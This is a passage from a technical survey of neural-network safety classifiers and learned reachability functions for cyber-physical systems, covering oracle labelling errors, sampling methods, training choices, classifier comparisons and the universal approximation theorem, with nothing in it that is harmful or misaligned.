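θ(t) = [a + (a + w)t] e^(−t), θ′(t) = [w − (a + w)t] e^(−t).

The pendulum stops swinging outward when θ′ is zero, at t = w/(a + w). Its angle at that moment is

peak = (a + w) exp(−w/(a + w)).

The state is positive if this peak exceeds the 45-degree limit (π/4, or 0.7854 radians). The same control law applies throughout. While the pendulum moves away from the vertical, θ + θ′ equals (a + w)e^(−t), which shrinks over time. After the peak, the pendulum returns towards the vertical without crossing it.

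| Starting angle and speed | Peak angle | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0 | 0.770 | Negative |
| 0.5, 1.0445 | 0.785 | On the boundary |
| 0.5, 1.05 | 0.787 | Positive |
| 0.5, 1.1 | 0.805 | Positive |

The peak always comes within one time unit, so the time bound of 5 does not affect these labels. If the pendulum swings outward and |θ| + |ω| exceeds 1.85, the controller applies no force and the pendulum passes the limit. If it first swings inward, it never reaches the limit. The formula therefore gives the exact boundary for the whole region that Phan and colleagues sampled, which covers angles up to 45 degrees and speeds up to 1.5 in either direction. Integrating over that region gives 12.3% positive states. The uniform test sample in their 2017 preprint contained 12.5%, which is within the chance variation expected from 10,000 draws.

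### Wrong and doubtful labels near the boundary

If the exact boundary between positive and negative states is known, we can measure how far an imperfect oracle moves it. The 2017 preprint defines a state as positive if a simulation from that state, recorded at a fixed time step, has a recorded point in the unsafe set. A pendulum that starts at (0.5, 1.05) exceeds the 45-degree limit (0.7854 radians) only from t = 0.61 to t = 0.75. With a step of 0.2, the trace records angles of 0.7848 at t = 0.6 and 0.7818 at t = 0.8, both within the limit, so the oracle labels a positive state negative.

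| Time step | Speed above which a start at 0.5 gets a positive label |
|---|---|
| Exact | 1.0445 |
| 0.1 | 1.0451 |
| 0.2 | 1.0518 |
| 0.5 | 1.0898 |
| 1.0 | 1.1349 |

If the simulator computes the recorded points accurately, this error can only cause unsafe states to be labelled safe, because any recorded point in the unsafe set is a real violation, but a violation between two points goes unrecorded. Training on these wrong labels teaches the network to miss unsafe states. With a step of 0.2, about 9 in every 10,000 pendulum states would get a wrong label. Phan and colleagues' best network made 2 errors on 10,000 uniformly sampled test states, so even a step that looks fairly fine could introduce more errors than the network itself makes.

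The 2018 simulator used ode45's event detection, which detects when a chosen quantity passes through zero. This is better than checking recorded points alone, but it can also miss what happens between points. According to MathWorks' *ODE Event Location*, the solver compares signs at the two ends of a step, so it can miss an even number of crossings in between. The pendulum that starts at (0.5, 1.05) crosses the limit twice, once going out and once coming back. MathWorks suggests tightening the error tolerances or setting a maximum step size. For the pendulum, an engineer could also have the solver detect when the speed is zero and check the angle there. The speed passes through zero only once on the way out and back, so a second crossing cannot restore its original sign and hide the event.

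dReal's tolerance causes doubt rather than error. With δ = 0.001, the loosened question is roughly whether the pendulum comes within 0.001 radians of the limit. (The solver also loosens the equations of motion, which widens the doubtful strip a little.) For a start at 0.5, speeds between about 1.0416 and 1.0445 are negative but too close to the boundary for a guaranteed proof. A similar strip of positive states lies on the other side.

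Labelling the undecided states positive can cause false alarms but not misses, which is the right choice wherever a miss does more harm. Few states are mislabelled when δ is small. At δ = 0.001, only about 7 pendulum states in 10,000 are negative but undecided. Gao, Kong and colleagues also argue that a system that would become unsafe under a tiny change should count as unsafe, because real machines always experience small disturbances.

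The same rule can mislabel safe states when the tool over-approximates. The trajectory starting at (0.5, 1.0) peaks 0.015 radians below the limit. If the tool's computed region extends more than 0.015 radians above that peak, it overlaps the unsafe set, and the rule labels a safe state positive. With a very loose tool, much of the safe region would be labelled positive, and the network would learn to raise alarms there.

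### Uniform sampling and the shortage of positive states

The simplest way to choose states is to sample them uniformly from the region of interest. Phan and colleagues usually draw the continuous variables first and then a mode whose conditions allow those values. Uniform sampling requires no knowledge of how the system behaves. It worked well without adjustment for the spiking neuron, because about 54% of the states were positive.

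Researchers also choose the region from which they sample states. Phan and colleagues sampled quadcopter altitudes only between 50 and 100. Their network had no training examples at an altitude of 20, where the quadcopter is closer to crashing, and its test results do not cover that case.

Uniform sampling works badly when positive states are rare. If one state in a hundred is positive, a uniform sample of 20,000 states contains only about 200 positive ones. Most of those may also be easy cases far from the boundary between positive and negative states. In the 2017 experiments, the errors clustered along this boundary, where even a large uniform sample contains few states. Of 20,000 uniformly drawn pendulum states, only about 80 have a speed within 0.01 of the boundary.

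Real operating data can be even more imbalanced. In *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained on drone flights with about 76 safe stretches of sensor data for every unsafe one. To reduce the imbalance, they score each safe stretch for erratic motion and relabel the most erratic ones as unsafe, with a probability that rises with the score.

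On the drone data, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases found with the share of alarms that are real, to 0.801. The best competing predictor scored 14.3 percentage points lower. On data from a four-legged robot that gets stuck in undergrowth, the score was only 0.522, a gain of 4.4 points. Some of the new labels are presumably false, since Ayotunde and colleagues say that a drone can fly erratically and still keep a safe distance from obstacles. The method makes sense for recorded data that nobody can extend, but an engineer with a working oracle would do better to generate more truly positive states.

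### Balanced and dynamics-aware sampling

*Balanced sampling* aims for equal numbers of positive and negative states. Phan and colleagues take the negative half from a uniform sample and generate the positive half separately. This gives the network many examples of the positive class, which matters most. It also changes the proportion of positive states, so anyone reading the output as a probability has to apply Elkan's correction first.

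The 2018 results do not show how much balancing helps. The standard network was 96.68% accurate on the powertrain with uniform data and 97.2% with balanced data, while on the helicopter its accuracy fell from 98.49% to 98.24%. Phan and colleagues found that neither kind of data was clearly better, and thought this was probably because they had tested each network on the same kind of sample they had trained it on. A fair comparison would test both networks on the same states.

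*Dynamics-aware sampling* draws states in proportion to how often the machine is likely to visit them. Phan and colleagues start many random runs from the initial states, continue them past the time bound, and record the states that occur. They then sample from that record and label the samples with the oracle. These samples provide the most relevant test for a classifier that will monitor a machine in ordinary operation. They are poor training data on their own, because a well-designed machine seldom visits positive states. Phan and colleagues therefore trained on half dynamics-aware and half uniform or balanced states, and tested on dynamics-aware states only.

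| Model | Error on uniform states, trained on uniform states | Error on visited states, trained on the uniform and dynamics-aware mix |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.19% | 0.09% |
| Pendulum | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Quadcopter | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| Cruise control | 0.05% | 0.86% |
| Helicopter | 1.51% | 1.23% |
| Powertrain | 3.32% | 0% |

The powertrain classifier went from the worst result to a perfect one, apparently because the powertrain mostly visits states that are easy to classify. The cruise controller classifier's error rate rose seventeenfold, even though half of its training data came from the distribution used in the test. A low error rate over the whole state space can therefore be a poor predictor of the error rate in use.

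Dynamics-aware sampling produces few of the states caused by disturbances such as gusts of wind unless the simulated runs include those disturbances. Drawing part of the training data by uniform or balanced sampling provides some protection.

Sun and colleagues sample states both from ordinary operation and through a deliberate search. Most states in a normal walk are trivially safe to stop from, so after an initial uniform sample, they draw part of each new batch from where the current network makes its largest errors.

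### Running the system backwards

Half of a balanced sample must be positive states, which uniform sampling finds slowly when they are rare. Phan and colleagues instead start from the unsafe set and work backwards to find states from which the system could have reached it.

To do this, Phan and colleagues build a *reverse automaton*. It has the same modes, variables and invariants as the original, but every rate of change has the opposite sign and every jump is reversed. If the original jumps from mode A to mode B under guard g and reset v, the reverse automaton jumps from B to A under guard v(g), the set of values that the original jump can produce, with a reset that undoes v. They prove that any trajectory of one automaton, played backwards, is a trajectory of the other. So if a backward run from an unsafe state lasts no longer than T, every safe state along it can be labelled positive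 without a separate check.

For the pendulum, take the unsafe state with angle 0.79 and speed zero. Following the motion back by 0.6 time units gives

angle = 0.79 × (1 − 0.6) × e^0.6 = 0.576, speed = 0.79 × 0.6 × e^0.6 = 0.864.

The formula for the peak confirms that a pendulum starting there swings out to exactly 0.79.

Jumps are harder to reverse because a reset can destroy information. In the neuron model, when the voltage reaches 30, it drops to −65 and a second variable, u, increases by 8. The reverse automaton can subtract 8 from u, but it cannot recover the voltage before the drop, so it allows any value of 30 or more. When a backward run reaches −65, it is also unclear whether the neuron has just jumped or drifted there. A deterministic system can thus have a nondeterministic reverse, and Phan and colleagues choose at random among the available transitions.

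The method fails when it is infeasible to compute which values could have led to a given result. Phan and colleagues mention resets that are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. A controller that stores a cryptographic hash of its sensor readings would be an example. A simulator supplied as a closed program poses a similar problem because the engineer has no equations to reverse.

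Even where the reversal works, it samples the positive states unevenly. Damping squeezes the pendulum's states together over time, so simulating it backwards spreads them apart. Under the control law above, a small patch of states grows by a factor of e^(2t) over a backward time t, or about 3.3 after 0.6 time units. The sample therefore tends to be thinner among states that take longer to fail, where an early warning would leave the most time to act.

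In the 2017 preprint, Phan and colleagues used a cruder method that needs no reversal. Whenever a uniform draw produced a positive state, they drew several more from a small area around it. This raised the positive share of the pendulum's training data from about one in eight to between 35% and 41%. The quadcopter's training sets were about 47% positive, compared with 72% under uniform sampling, so they must have added negative states for that system instead. The method works with any simulator, but it can only add states near those it has already found, so the training data will still lack any small, isolated region of positive states that the first draw missed.

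### How the mistakes show up later

| Mistake | Effect on the classifier | Does a test set made the same way reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time step too coarse | Misses close to the boundary | No, because the wrong answer matches the wrong label |
| δ too large or computed region too wide | False alarms close to the boundary | No, for the same reason |
| Too few positive states | Many misses despite high accuracy | Yes, if the engineer looks at the miss rate and has enough positive test states |
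| Sampled states unlike those in operation | Errors of either kind where training examples are scarce | No, but a test on visited states can |
| Inaccurate model of the machine | Errors of either kind, possibly anywhere | No, only data from the real machine can |

The first two mistakes are easy to check for. An engineer can take a few hundred states where the network's output is close to its threshold, relabel them with a step or δ ten times smaller, and count how many labels change. If the count is not close to zero, the original oracle was too coarse.

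An inaccurate model is harder to detect because every label can be correct for the simulated machine and wrong for the real one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a partial check. The researchers had estimated a region of states from which a trusted controller could recover. They repeatedly simulated starts along the edge of that region, changing the model's parameters by 5%, and found none that failed. They add that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. It also tests only for errors in the parameters, not for forces the model leaves out.

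Sun and colleagues rely less on the simulator by starting their simulations from states recorded on the real robot, so that only the emergency stop is simulated. They also vary the simulated physics at random, so that the labels do not all depend on one exact value of a parameter such as friction.

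## Training the network

Training fits the network's weights and biases, a few hundred numbers in all, to the labelled states. Phan and colleagues used the same procedure for all six of their models. It is easiest to follow for the pendulum, which has only two variables.

### From labelled states to a classifier

The variables first need a common scale. In the quadcopter data, vertical speed ranges from −150 to 150, but the rate of turn about one axis only ranges from −0.05 to 0.05. An untrained network given the raw numbers would react to almost nothing but the speed. The software therefore finds the smallest and largest value of each variable in the training set and computes

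scaled x = −1 + 2(x − x_min)/(x_max − x_min).

The pendulum's training states cover angles up to 0.785 and speeds up to 1.5 in either direction. Dividing each value by its maximum turns the state (0.5, 1.05) into roughly (0.64, 0.70).

The scaled state then passes through four layers, each of which computes σᵢ(Wᵢp + bᵢ) from the previous layer's output p.

In the default network, the three hidden layers have ten units, or neurons, each. They use σ(z) = 2/(1 + e^(−2z)) − 1, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 better known as the hyperbolic tangent. The output layer has one unit, whose curve runs from 0 to 1. For the pendulum, the weights and biases add up as follows:

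- First hidden layer: 2 × 10 weights + 10 biases = 30
- Second hidden layer: 10 × 10 weights + 10 biases = 110
- Third hidden layer: 10 × 10 weights + 10 biases = 110
- Output layer: 10 weights + 1 bias = 11

The total is 261. Each further input adds only ten weights, so a network for the 29 variables of the helicopter needs 531.

The starting weights are partly random. Phan and colleagues set them with the Nguyen–Widrow method, which spreads the steep parts of the units' curves across the input range. The first outputs are still meaningless. The program compares each one with the state's label b, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and averages the squared differences over the n training states:

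E = (1/n) Σ (N(sₖ) − bₖ)².

Next, backpropagation works from the output layer back to the input, calculating how a small change in each of the 261 numbers would change E. An optimiser uses these slopes to adjust all the numbers at once, and the cycle repeats.

If training runs for too long, the network can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the training sample. Phan and colleagues give no stopping rule, but they used MATLAB's train function, which by default sets aside 15% of the examples and stops once the error on them has failed to improve six times in a row. After training, the weights stay fixed, and applying the threshold to the output turns the network into a classifier.

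### The loss and the optimiser

Training minimises a function called the *loss*. For a classifier, this is usually *cross-entropy* rather than squared error. The cross-entropy is −ln N(s) for a positive state and −ln(1 − N(s)) for a negative one. The usual optimiser is stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small downhill steps, each based on a random batch of examples.

Cross-entropy is attractive for safety work because it corrects confident misses more strongly than squared error does. Suppose the network gives a positive state an output of 0.01. The output curve is almost flat there, so the slope of the squared error with respect to the last unit's input is only 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. With cross-entropy the slope is 0.99, about 50 times as large.

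Phan and colleagues nevertheless got better results from squared error, which they minimised with the *Levenberg–Marquardt* algorithm. Let e be the list of errors N(sₖ) − bₖ, and let J be the table of slopes of every error with respect to every weight. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = −(JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹ Jᵀe.

When μ is large, the step is short and goes straight downhill. When μ is small, the step goes to where the total error would be lowest if the individual errors changed linearly with the weights. The program lowers μ after a step that reduces the error and raises it after one that does not. Because each step takes account of curvature, training slows much less on flat stretches than it does with plain gradient descent.

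In their 2017 preprint, Phan and colleagues report that training took 1 to 9 seconds on 10,000 states and 2 to 19 seconds on 20,000 states.

This result does not show that squared error is the better loss, because Phan and colleagues give no figures for the comparison and describe changing the loss and the optimiser together. The standard Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm requires a sum of squares, so choosing it largely determines the loss. It also suits only small networks, because JᵀJ has one row and one column for each weight. With 261 weights it is a 261-by-261 matrix, but with 500,000 it would have 250 billion entries and fill about two terabytes.

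Sun and colleagues used cross-entropy for their humanoid robot. They point out that minimising it over many stops, each labelled only as a success or a failure, pushes the network's output towards the probability of success. (Squared error has the same ideal minimum.) But their loss weights the two classes differently to offset the shortage of unsafe examples, and this moves the minimum. If every unsafe example counted three times, a state from which half the stops fail would ideally get an output of 0.75 for "unsafe" instead of 0.5. Elkan's correction for a changed class mix can undo the shift.

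Many more outputs also fell near 0.5 than the theory would suggest. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, moving the threshold from 0.47 to 0.57 changed the predicted label of 37% of the safe states and 18% of the unsafe ones. Sun and colleagues describe their simulated labels as nearly deterministic, so the true probabilities should mostly lie close to 0 or 1.

### The six-system comparison

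To check whether networks were the right tool, Phan and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on 20,000 uniformly sampled states of each model and tested them on 10,000 more. Two of the networks had three hidden layers of ten units, one with the S-shaped curve and the other with *rectified linear units* (ReLU), which return z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A third, shallow network had one hidden layer of 20 units with the S-shaped curve.

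The other classifiers in the comparison were a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes; a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each to a single variable; and the nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns the label of the closest training state. Each table cell gives the accuracy, then the false-negative share, both in per cent.

| System | Deep network, S-shaped units | Deep network, ReLU | Shallow network | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
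|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.98 / 0 | 99.93 / 0.04 | 99.81 / 0 | 99.84 / 0 | 99.60 / 0.17 | 99.69 / 0.14 |
| Neuron | 99.81 / 0.10 | 99.52 / 0.29 | 99.17 / 0.43 | 98.73 / 0.75 | 99.30 / 0.37 | 97.03 / 1.22 |
| Quadcopter | 99.83 / 0.10 | 99.89 / 0.06 | 99.85 / 0.08 | 97.33 / 0.69 | 99.52 / 0.20 | 99.53 / 0.25 |
| Cruise control | 99.95 / 0.01 | 99.98 / 0 | 99.84 / 0.15 | 99.88 / 0.10 | 99.84 / 0.08 | 99.49 / 0.33 |
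| Powertrain | 96.68 / 1.28 | 96.21 / 1.08 | 96.02 / 1.37 | 92.26 / 3.48 | 95.59 / 2.19 | 71.44 / 14.51 |
| Helicopter | 98.49 / 0.84 | 98.00 / 0.96 | 97.69 / 1.25 | 95.58 / 2.42 | 80.07 / 9.80 | 67.39 / 16.98 |

The second figures for the neuron and the quadcopter may be false-positive shares, because one of the two early papers has swapped column labels. If so, correcting them would change the deep networks' figures little but would nearly triple the support vector machine's figure for the quadcopter.

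On the pendulum, the choice of classifier hardly matters. The deep network with S-shaped activations made 2 errors in 10,000, and the decision tree, the worst of the six, made 40. The support vector machine missed no unsafe states. On the helicopter, the same network made 151 errors, the support vector machine 442, the tree 1,993 and the nearest-neighbour rule 3,261. The nearest-neighbour rule does badly because, with 29 variables, even the closest of 20,000 training states is usually far away. The tree tests one variable at a time, so it needs many tests to approximate a boundary that depends on several variables together.

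The number of variables is only part of the explanation. The powertrain has far fewer variables than the helicopter, yet the nearest-neighbour rule reached only 71% on it, while the tree came within about one percentage point of the best network.

The helicopter's miss rate is higher than its false-negative share of 0.84%. Phan and colleagues repeated the comparison with balanced data, in which half the states are positive, so there the miss rate is simply twice the share. It comes to about 1.6% for the S-shaped deep network and 35% for the nearest-neighbour rule. (With a million uniform training states in place of 20,000, the network's accuracy on the helicopter rose to 99.92%.)

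In all of these tests, the training and test states came from the same distribution, so the figures measure how well a classifier interpolates between states like those in its training data. They are less reliable for predicting how it will perform in a running system, as the cruise controller's results on visited states showed.

### Units, size and extra inputs

ReLU is popular in large networks because it takes little computation and its slope does not shrink as z grows, which helps training signals pass through many layers. This advantage is small in a network with only three thin layers. The S-shaped units were more accurate on four of the six systems. ReLU was more accurate on the other two, but only by six states in 10,000 on the quadcopter and three on the cruise controller. On the powertrain, the ReLU network was less accurate overall but missed fewer unsafe states, 108 against 128.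 That difference is small enough to be chance, but a ranking by accuracy alone would not show it.

Using a shallow network instead of a deep one reduced accuracy only slightly, and Phan and colleagues describe the loss as minor, but the number of errors on the neuron rose from 19 to 83. The shallow network also has fewer than a third as many weights as the deep one (81 against 261 for two inputs), so the comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of size.

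They also varied the number of layers and units systematically. A single layer of five units was too small for the pendulum and the neuron, while larger networks tended to overfit on the quadcopter and the cruise controller. No other size was consistently better than three layers of ten units each. Convolutional networks did worse, which is unsurprising because they rely on patterns among neighbouring inputs, such as pixels, and the order of a machine's state variables is arbitrary.

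In Phan and colleagues' 2017 tests, a majority vote of five networks gave the best results, cutting errors on the quadcopter from 17 to 7 in 10,000. But each network had its own training set, so together the five were trained on five times as many labelled states as a single network. One network trained on all that data might also have improved.

Phan and colleagues also tested networks that take the system's constants as extra inputs. They used the neuron model, let up to five constants vary by 50% either side of their normal values, and trained on 110,000 states. Accuracy was 99.8% with one extra input, 99.7% with two and 97.9% with three, while the false-negative share rose from 0.2% to 1.6%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the input space, which grows exponentially with the number of constants, while the training set stayed the same size.

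That may be only part of the reason, because accuracy did not keep falling steadily. It was 98.1% with four constants and 97.8% with five. The third constant is the voltage to which the neuron drops after a spike. Its normal value is −65, just above the unsafe limit of −68.5. About 45% of the sampled values are below that limit, and with those values any spike puts the neuron straight into the unsafe set. The network therefore had to learn an abrupt new boundary as well as an extra dimension.

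### Learning from an equation instead of labels

This training needs an oracle to label states, but there may be no practical oracle when the question is whether the *best* control could keep a system safe. A simulator can follow one controller but cannot try every possible control against every possible disturbance. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) trained a network for this question without labels. The network takes a state x and the remaining time τ and estimates the value function V(τ, x), which is positive if some control can avoid the unsafe set.

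The training signal comes from an equation that the true value function satisfies:

max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x)} = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x).

Here g(x) is the present distance to the unsafe set, ∇V lists the slopes of V along the state variables, and

H(x, ∇V) = max over controls u, min over disturbances d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d),

where f gives the system's rates of change. H is thus the rate at which the best control can raise V against the worst disturbance. The term V − g(x) can never be positive because the closest approach to the unsafe set cannot be farther away than the present position.

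For example, suppose a boat is x metres from some rocks. Its engine can move it at up to 1 metre per second and the current at up to 2, each in either direction. If the engine pushes away from the rocks at full speed while the current pushes toward them at full speed, the boat gets 1 metre closer every second, so V = x − τ. The slope of V along x is 1, so H = 1 − 2 = −1. Since ∂V/∂τ is also −1, the equation's first term is 0. The second term is −τ, so the larger of the two is 0, which satisfies the equation.

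Suppose a partly trained network has learned V = x − 0.5τ. At a distance of 0.8 metres with one second left, it classifies the boat as safe by a margin of 0.3 metres, although the current can drive the boat onto the rocks. The first term is now −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 instead of 0. The program can detect this error and adjust the weights to reduce it without knowing the right answer for that state.

The loss is the average size of such discrepancies at random states and times. It treats positive and negative discrepancies alike, so the over-cautious guess V = x − 1.5τ would also score 0.5 at this point. Givens and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with a one-sided version.

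A constant V can also satisfy the first line of the equation. If V is −5 everywhere, all its slopes are zero, and the maximum is 0 wherever g(x) is at least −5. Training therefore also has to enforce the condition V(0, x) = g(x). Bansal and Tomlin added a second penalty for this. Newer versions, including the one Givens and colleagues use as a baseline, build this condition in by defining V = g(x) + τ · N(τ, x), which equals g(x) when no time remains.

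Because the loss contains the network's slopes, the type of unit matters much more than it did for labelled states. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin used sine units, whose slopes are also smooth waves. On a three-variable pursuit problem, they compared these with ReLU, hyperbolic tangent and sigmoid units, using five random starts for each. All three alternatives, including the one that worked best in Phan and colleagues' hidden layers, had a mean squared error about ten times that of the sine network.

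### What the two routes cost

Bansal and Tomlin first trained on τ = 0 alone for 10,000 iterations, then gradually extended the range of times over another 100,000 so that correct values could spread from short horizons to long ones. Each iteration used about 65,000 random states, or about seven billion in total. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor. The resulting unsafe region differed from the exact one over 0.43% of the volume.

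Newer work has kept the network the same size and varied the amount of training. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) reports one of the largest amounts, with up to 400,000 points in each iteration.

| Work | Variables | Hidden layers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, 2018 | 2–29 | 3 of 10 units | 20,000 labelled states, 2–19 seconds |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Humanoid robot | Not reported | About 700 to 12,600 labelled states in the main simulation tests |
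| Bansal and Tomlin, 2020 | 3–10 | 3 of 512 units | 110,000–160,000 iterations, 16–25 hours |
| Givens and colleagues, 2026 | 3–13 | 3 of 512 units | 15,000–104,000 epochs, about 65,000 points per iteration |
| *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, 2026 | 6 | 3 of 512 units | 240,000 iterations, 90,000–400,000 points in each |

A network with three layers of 512 units has more than 500,000 weights, about 2,000 times as many as the pendulum classifier has. These projects therefore use Adam, a refined form of stochastic gradient descent, instead of Levenberg–Marquardt.

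Researchers disagree about whether training stays manageable for larger systems. Bansal and Tomlin found that going from three variables to six added only about an hour, and they argue that training time depends on the complexity of the value function. But their six-variable problem was the same pursuit game written in different coordinates, so its value function was no more complicated. They do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach as data-inefficient, particularly on high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics and constraints.

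The standard method failed completely on a spacecraft-docking problem. According to *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), the training signal almost vanished over most of the state space, and errors at short horizons built up into larger ones at long horizons. The remedy was to reintroduce some labels, using approximate values from a planner that simulates possible controls.

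Such labels can also introduce errors. Givens and colleagues tested MADR, a 2025 method that adds planner labels to DeepReach, on the three-variable pursuit problem. MADR's unsafe region overlapped the true one slightly better than DeepReach's (95.2% against 93.9%), but the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.7%.

Training can also avoid using the slopes. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) simulates one step with each control at its upper and lower limit and compares the network's values for the resulting states. The paper tests this method on problems with up to 80 variables.

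### Choosing between them

An engineer who wants to monitor an existing controller will usually be better off training the network on labelled states. The oracle can be a simulator whose equations are hidden, and the model can include sudden jumps between modes, which the equation above does not cover. The engineer can also set some labelled states aside and count how many unsafe ones the network misses. The network is valid only for that controller, so if the controller changes, the states need new labels.

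DeepReach needs the equations of motion and a quick way to calculate H. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) notes that existing methods of this kind typically assume an explicit formula for H. According to Bansal and Tomlin, most mechanical systems have one, because the control and the disturbance enter their equations linearly. The trained network provides a safety margin and a fallback control, which maximises ∇V · f to steer the system away from danger as fast as possible. For large systems, however, there may be no correct labels for checking the margin or the fallback.

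*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends classical grid methods when the equations are known and there are few variables, and networks trained on the equation when there are many. For a system available only as a black box, the paper suggests reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a safe control policy by trial and error.

One can also compute exact values on a grid and train a network to reproduce them, for example to cover many different obstacle layouts. The grid solver then acts as the oracle. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the accuracy of the training targets limits that of the network, as with any labelled data.

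## What universal approximation promises and what limits precision

Wrong labels limit a network's accuracy, and the network itself would limit it too if no choice of weights could reproduce F∗, the function that gives every state its correct label. The universal approximation theorem largely removes this second worry, and Phan and colleagues cite it as their theoretical justification for using networks. But its guarantee is narrower than its name suggests, and an engineer still has to find out how large the network must be and how many labelled states it needs.

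### The theorem

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, studied networks with one hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = β₁Ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + β_qΨ(w_q·x + b_q).

Here x is a list of r input numbers, q is the number of hidden units, and Ψ is a *squashing function*: any function that never decreases and runs from 0 at the far left to 1 at the far right. They proved two things about such networks, whatever the squashing function and the number of inputs:

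- For any continuous function g, any closed and bounded region and any ε > 0, some network is within ε of g at every point of the region.
- For any Borel-measurable function g, any probability distribution μ over the inputs and any ε > 0, some network satisfies ρ_μ(f, g) < ε.

Borel-measurable functions form a very broad class that includes functions with jumps. A yes-or-no function such as F∗ belongs to it if its positive region is a *Borel set*, a set one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. (A collection is countable if one can list its members in a sequence, which is possible for the fractions but not for all real numbers.) Functions outside the class exist, but Hornik and his co-authors call them pathological.

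The distance in the second statement is

ρ_μ(f, g) = inf {ε > 0 : μ{x : |f(x) − g(x)| > ε} < ε}.

Two functions are close in this sense if they are unlikely to differ by more than a small amount. If a network N has ρ_μ(N, F∗) < 0.001, then more than 99.9% of the states drawn from μ get an output within 0.001 of the correct label, 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.5 classifies all of these states correctly. The remaining states can get any output.

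This matters when positive states are rare. If one state in 2,000 is positive, a network that outputs 0 everywhere is already within 0.001 of F∗, but it misses every unsafe state. The theorem holds for every ε, so better networks exist, but guaranteeing a miss rate below 1% here would require an ε of 0.000005.

The choice of network may also depend on μ. A network that is accurate on uniformly drawn states can be much less accurate on the states a machine visits, as happened with the cruise controller.

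The networks in the 2018 experiments differ slightly from the formula above, but the result still applies. Hornik and colleagues extend it to several hidden layers. The hyperbolic tangent becomes a squashing function after rescaling. A rectified linear unit is not a squashing function because it grows without limit, but the difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is a squashing function.

### Does it cover F∗?

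To apply the theorem, Phan and colleagues had to show that the positive region is a Borel set. Their proof makes three assumptions:

1. The state space is closed and bounded, with each mode coded as a number.
2. Only rational times count, so the analysis ignores anything that happens at an irrational time.
3. F∗ is constant on the smallest box with rational corners that contains a given state.

They defend the last two by pointing out that software tools work with numbers of limited precision anyway.

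Phan and colleagues first consider R(s, T), the set of states that the system can reach from s within the time bound. They argue that an automaton with finitely many modes has finitely many trajectories from s. Each trajectory passes through one state at each rational time, and there are countably many rational times, so R(s, T) is a Borel set. The third assumption then lets them describe the positive region through states with rational coordinates. There are countably many of these too, so the positive region is a countable union of Borel sets and is therefore Borel.

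The claim about finitely many trajectories is wrong for automata whose jump times are nondeterministic. For example, a model of a car that may start braking at any moment in the next ten seconds needs only two modes, but it has a different trajectory for each possible moment. There are infinitely many trajectories even if braking can begin only at rational times.

However, having countably many trajectories is enough, and the second assumption ensures this. By Phan and colleagues' definition, every trajectory has a finite list of jump times. There are only countably many finite lists of rational numbers, and in a model with finitely many transitions, there are finitely many choices at each jump. The set of trajectories from s is therefore countable, so R(s, T) is countable and hence Borel.

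Restricting time to rational values also breaks some of the models. The quadcopter switches modes at an altitude of exactly 500. If it gets there after √2 time units, the rational-time model has no moment when it can switch. Restoring continuous time fixes the quadcopter model but gives the car uncountably many trajectories again.

The third assumption also needs repair. A state with irrational coordinates has no smallest box with rational corners, because a smaller one always exists. The assumption makes sense if the corners must be numbers that a computer can store, of which there are finitely many in a bounded space. In that case F∗ has one label per box, and the positive region is a finite union of boxes. It is then obviously a Borel set, no matter how many trajectories there are. (The printed proof equates the positive region with its rational states alone. These have zero volume, so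 the boxes around them have to be included.)

The repaired proof covers a rounded version of F∗, but standard mathematics can also handle the exact one when the system is deterministic and its unsafe set is open. The pendulum, which is unsafe at any angle beyond 45 degrees, is an example. A trajectory that enters an open set stays there for at least a short interval, and every interval contains a rational time, so checking only rational times is enough. The positive region is therefore a countable union, over all rational t up to T, of the sets of starting states that lead to an unsafe state at time t. Each of these sets is Borel if the state at time t is a Borel function of the starting state.

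In the car example, each starting state can be paired with a braking time, and the positive region is the projection of the dangerous pairs onto the space of starting states. This projection need not be a Borel set. But a classical theorem of Lusin implies that, if the model's equations and conditions are Borel, the projection differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero. The distance ρ_μ is unaffected by such differences, so Phan and colleagues' conclusion still holds, although their argument for it fails.

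### A jump that no continuous network can follow

F∗ jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of the positive region, while a network's output changes continuously. Two states very close together on opposite sides of the boundary get almost the same output, although one should get 0 and the other 1, so the output is wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them. No network can therefore be uniformly close to F∗, and only the theorem's probabilistic statement applies to F∗.

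Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, independently reached similar results and concluded that continuity always forces some incorrect decisions, although their total volume can be as small as desired. This is slightly too pessimistic for a classifier with a threshold. Its labels are all correct if the output crosses the threshold exactly at the true boundary, however gradually, but it is hard to get the crossing in the right place.

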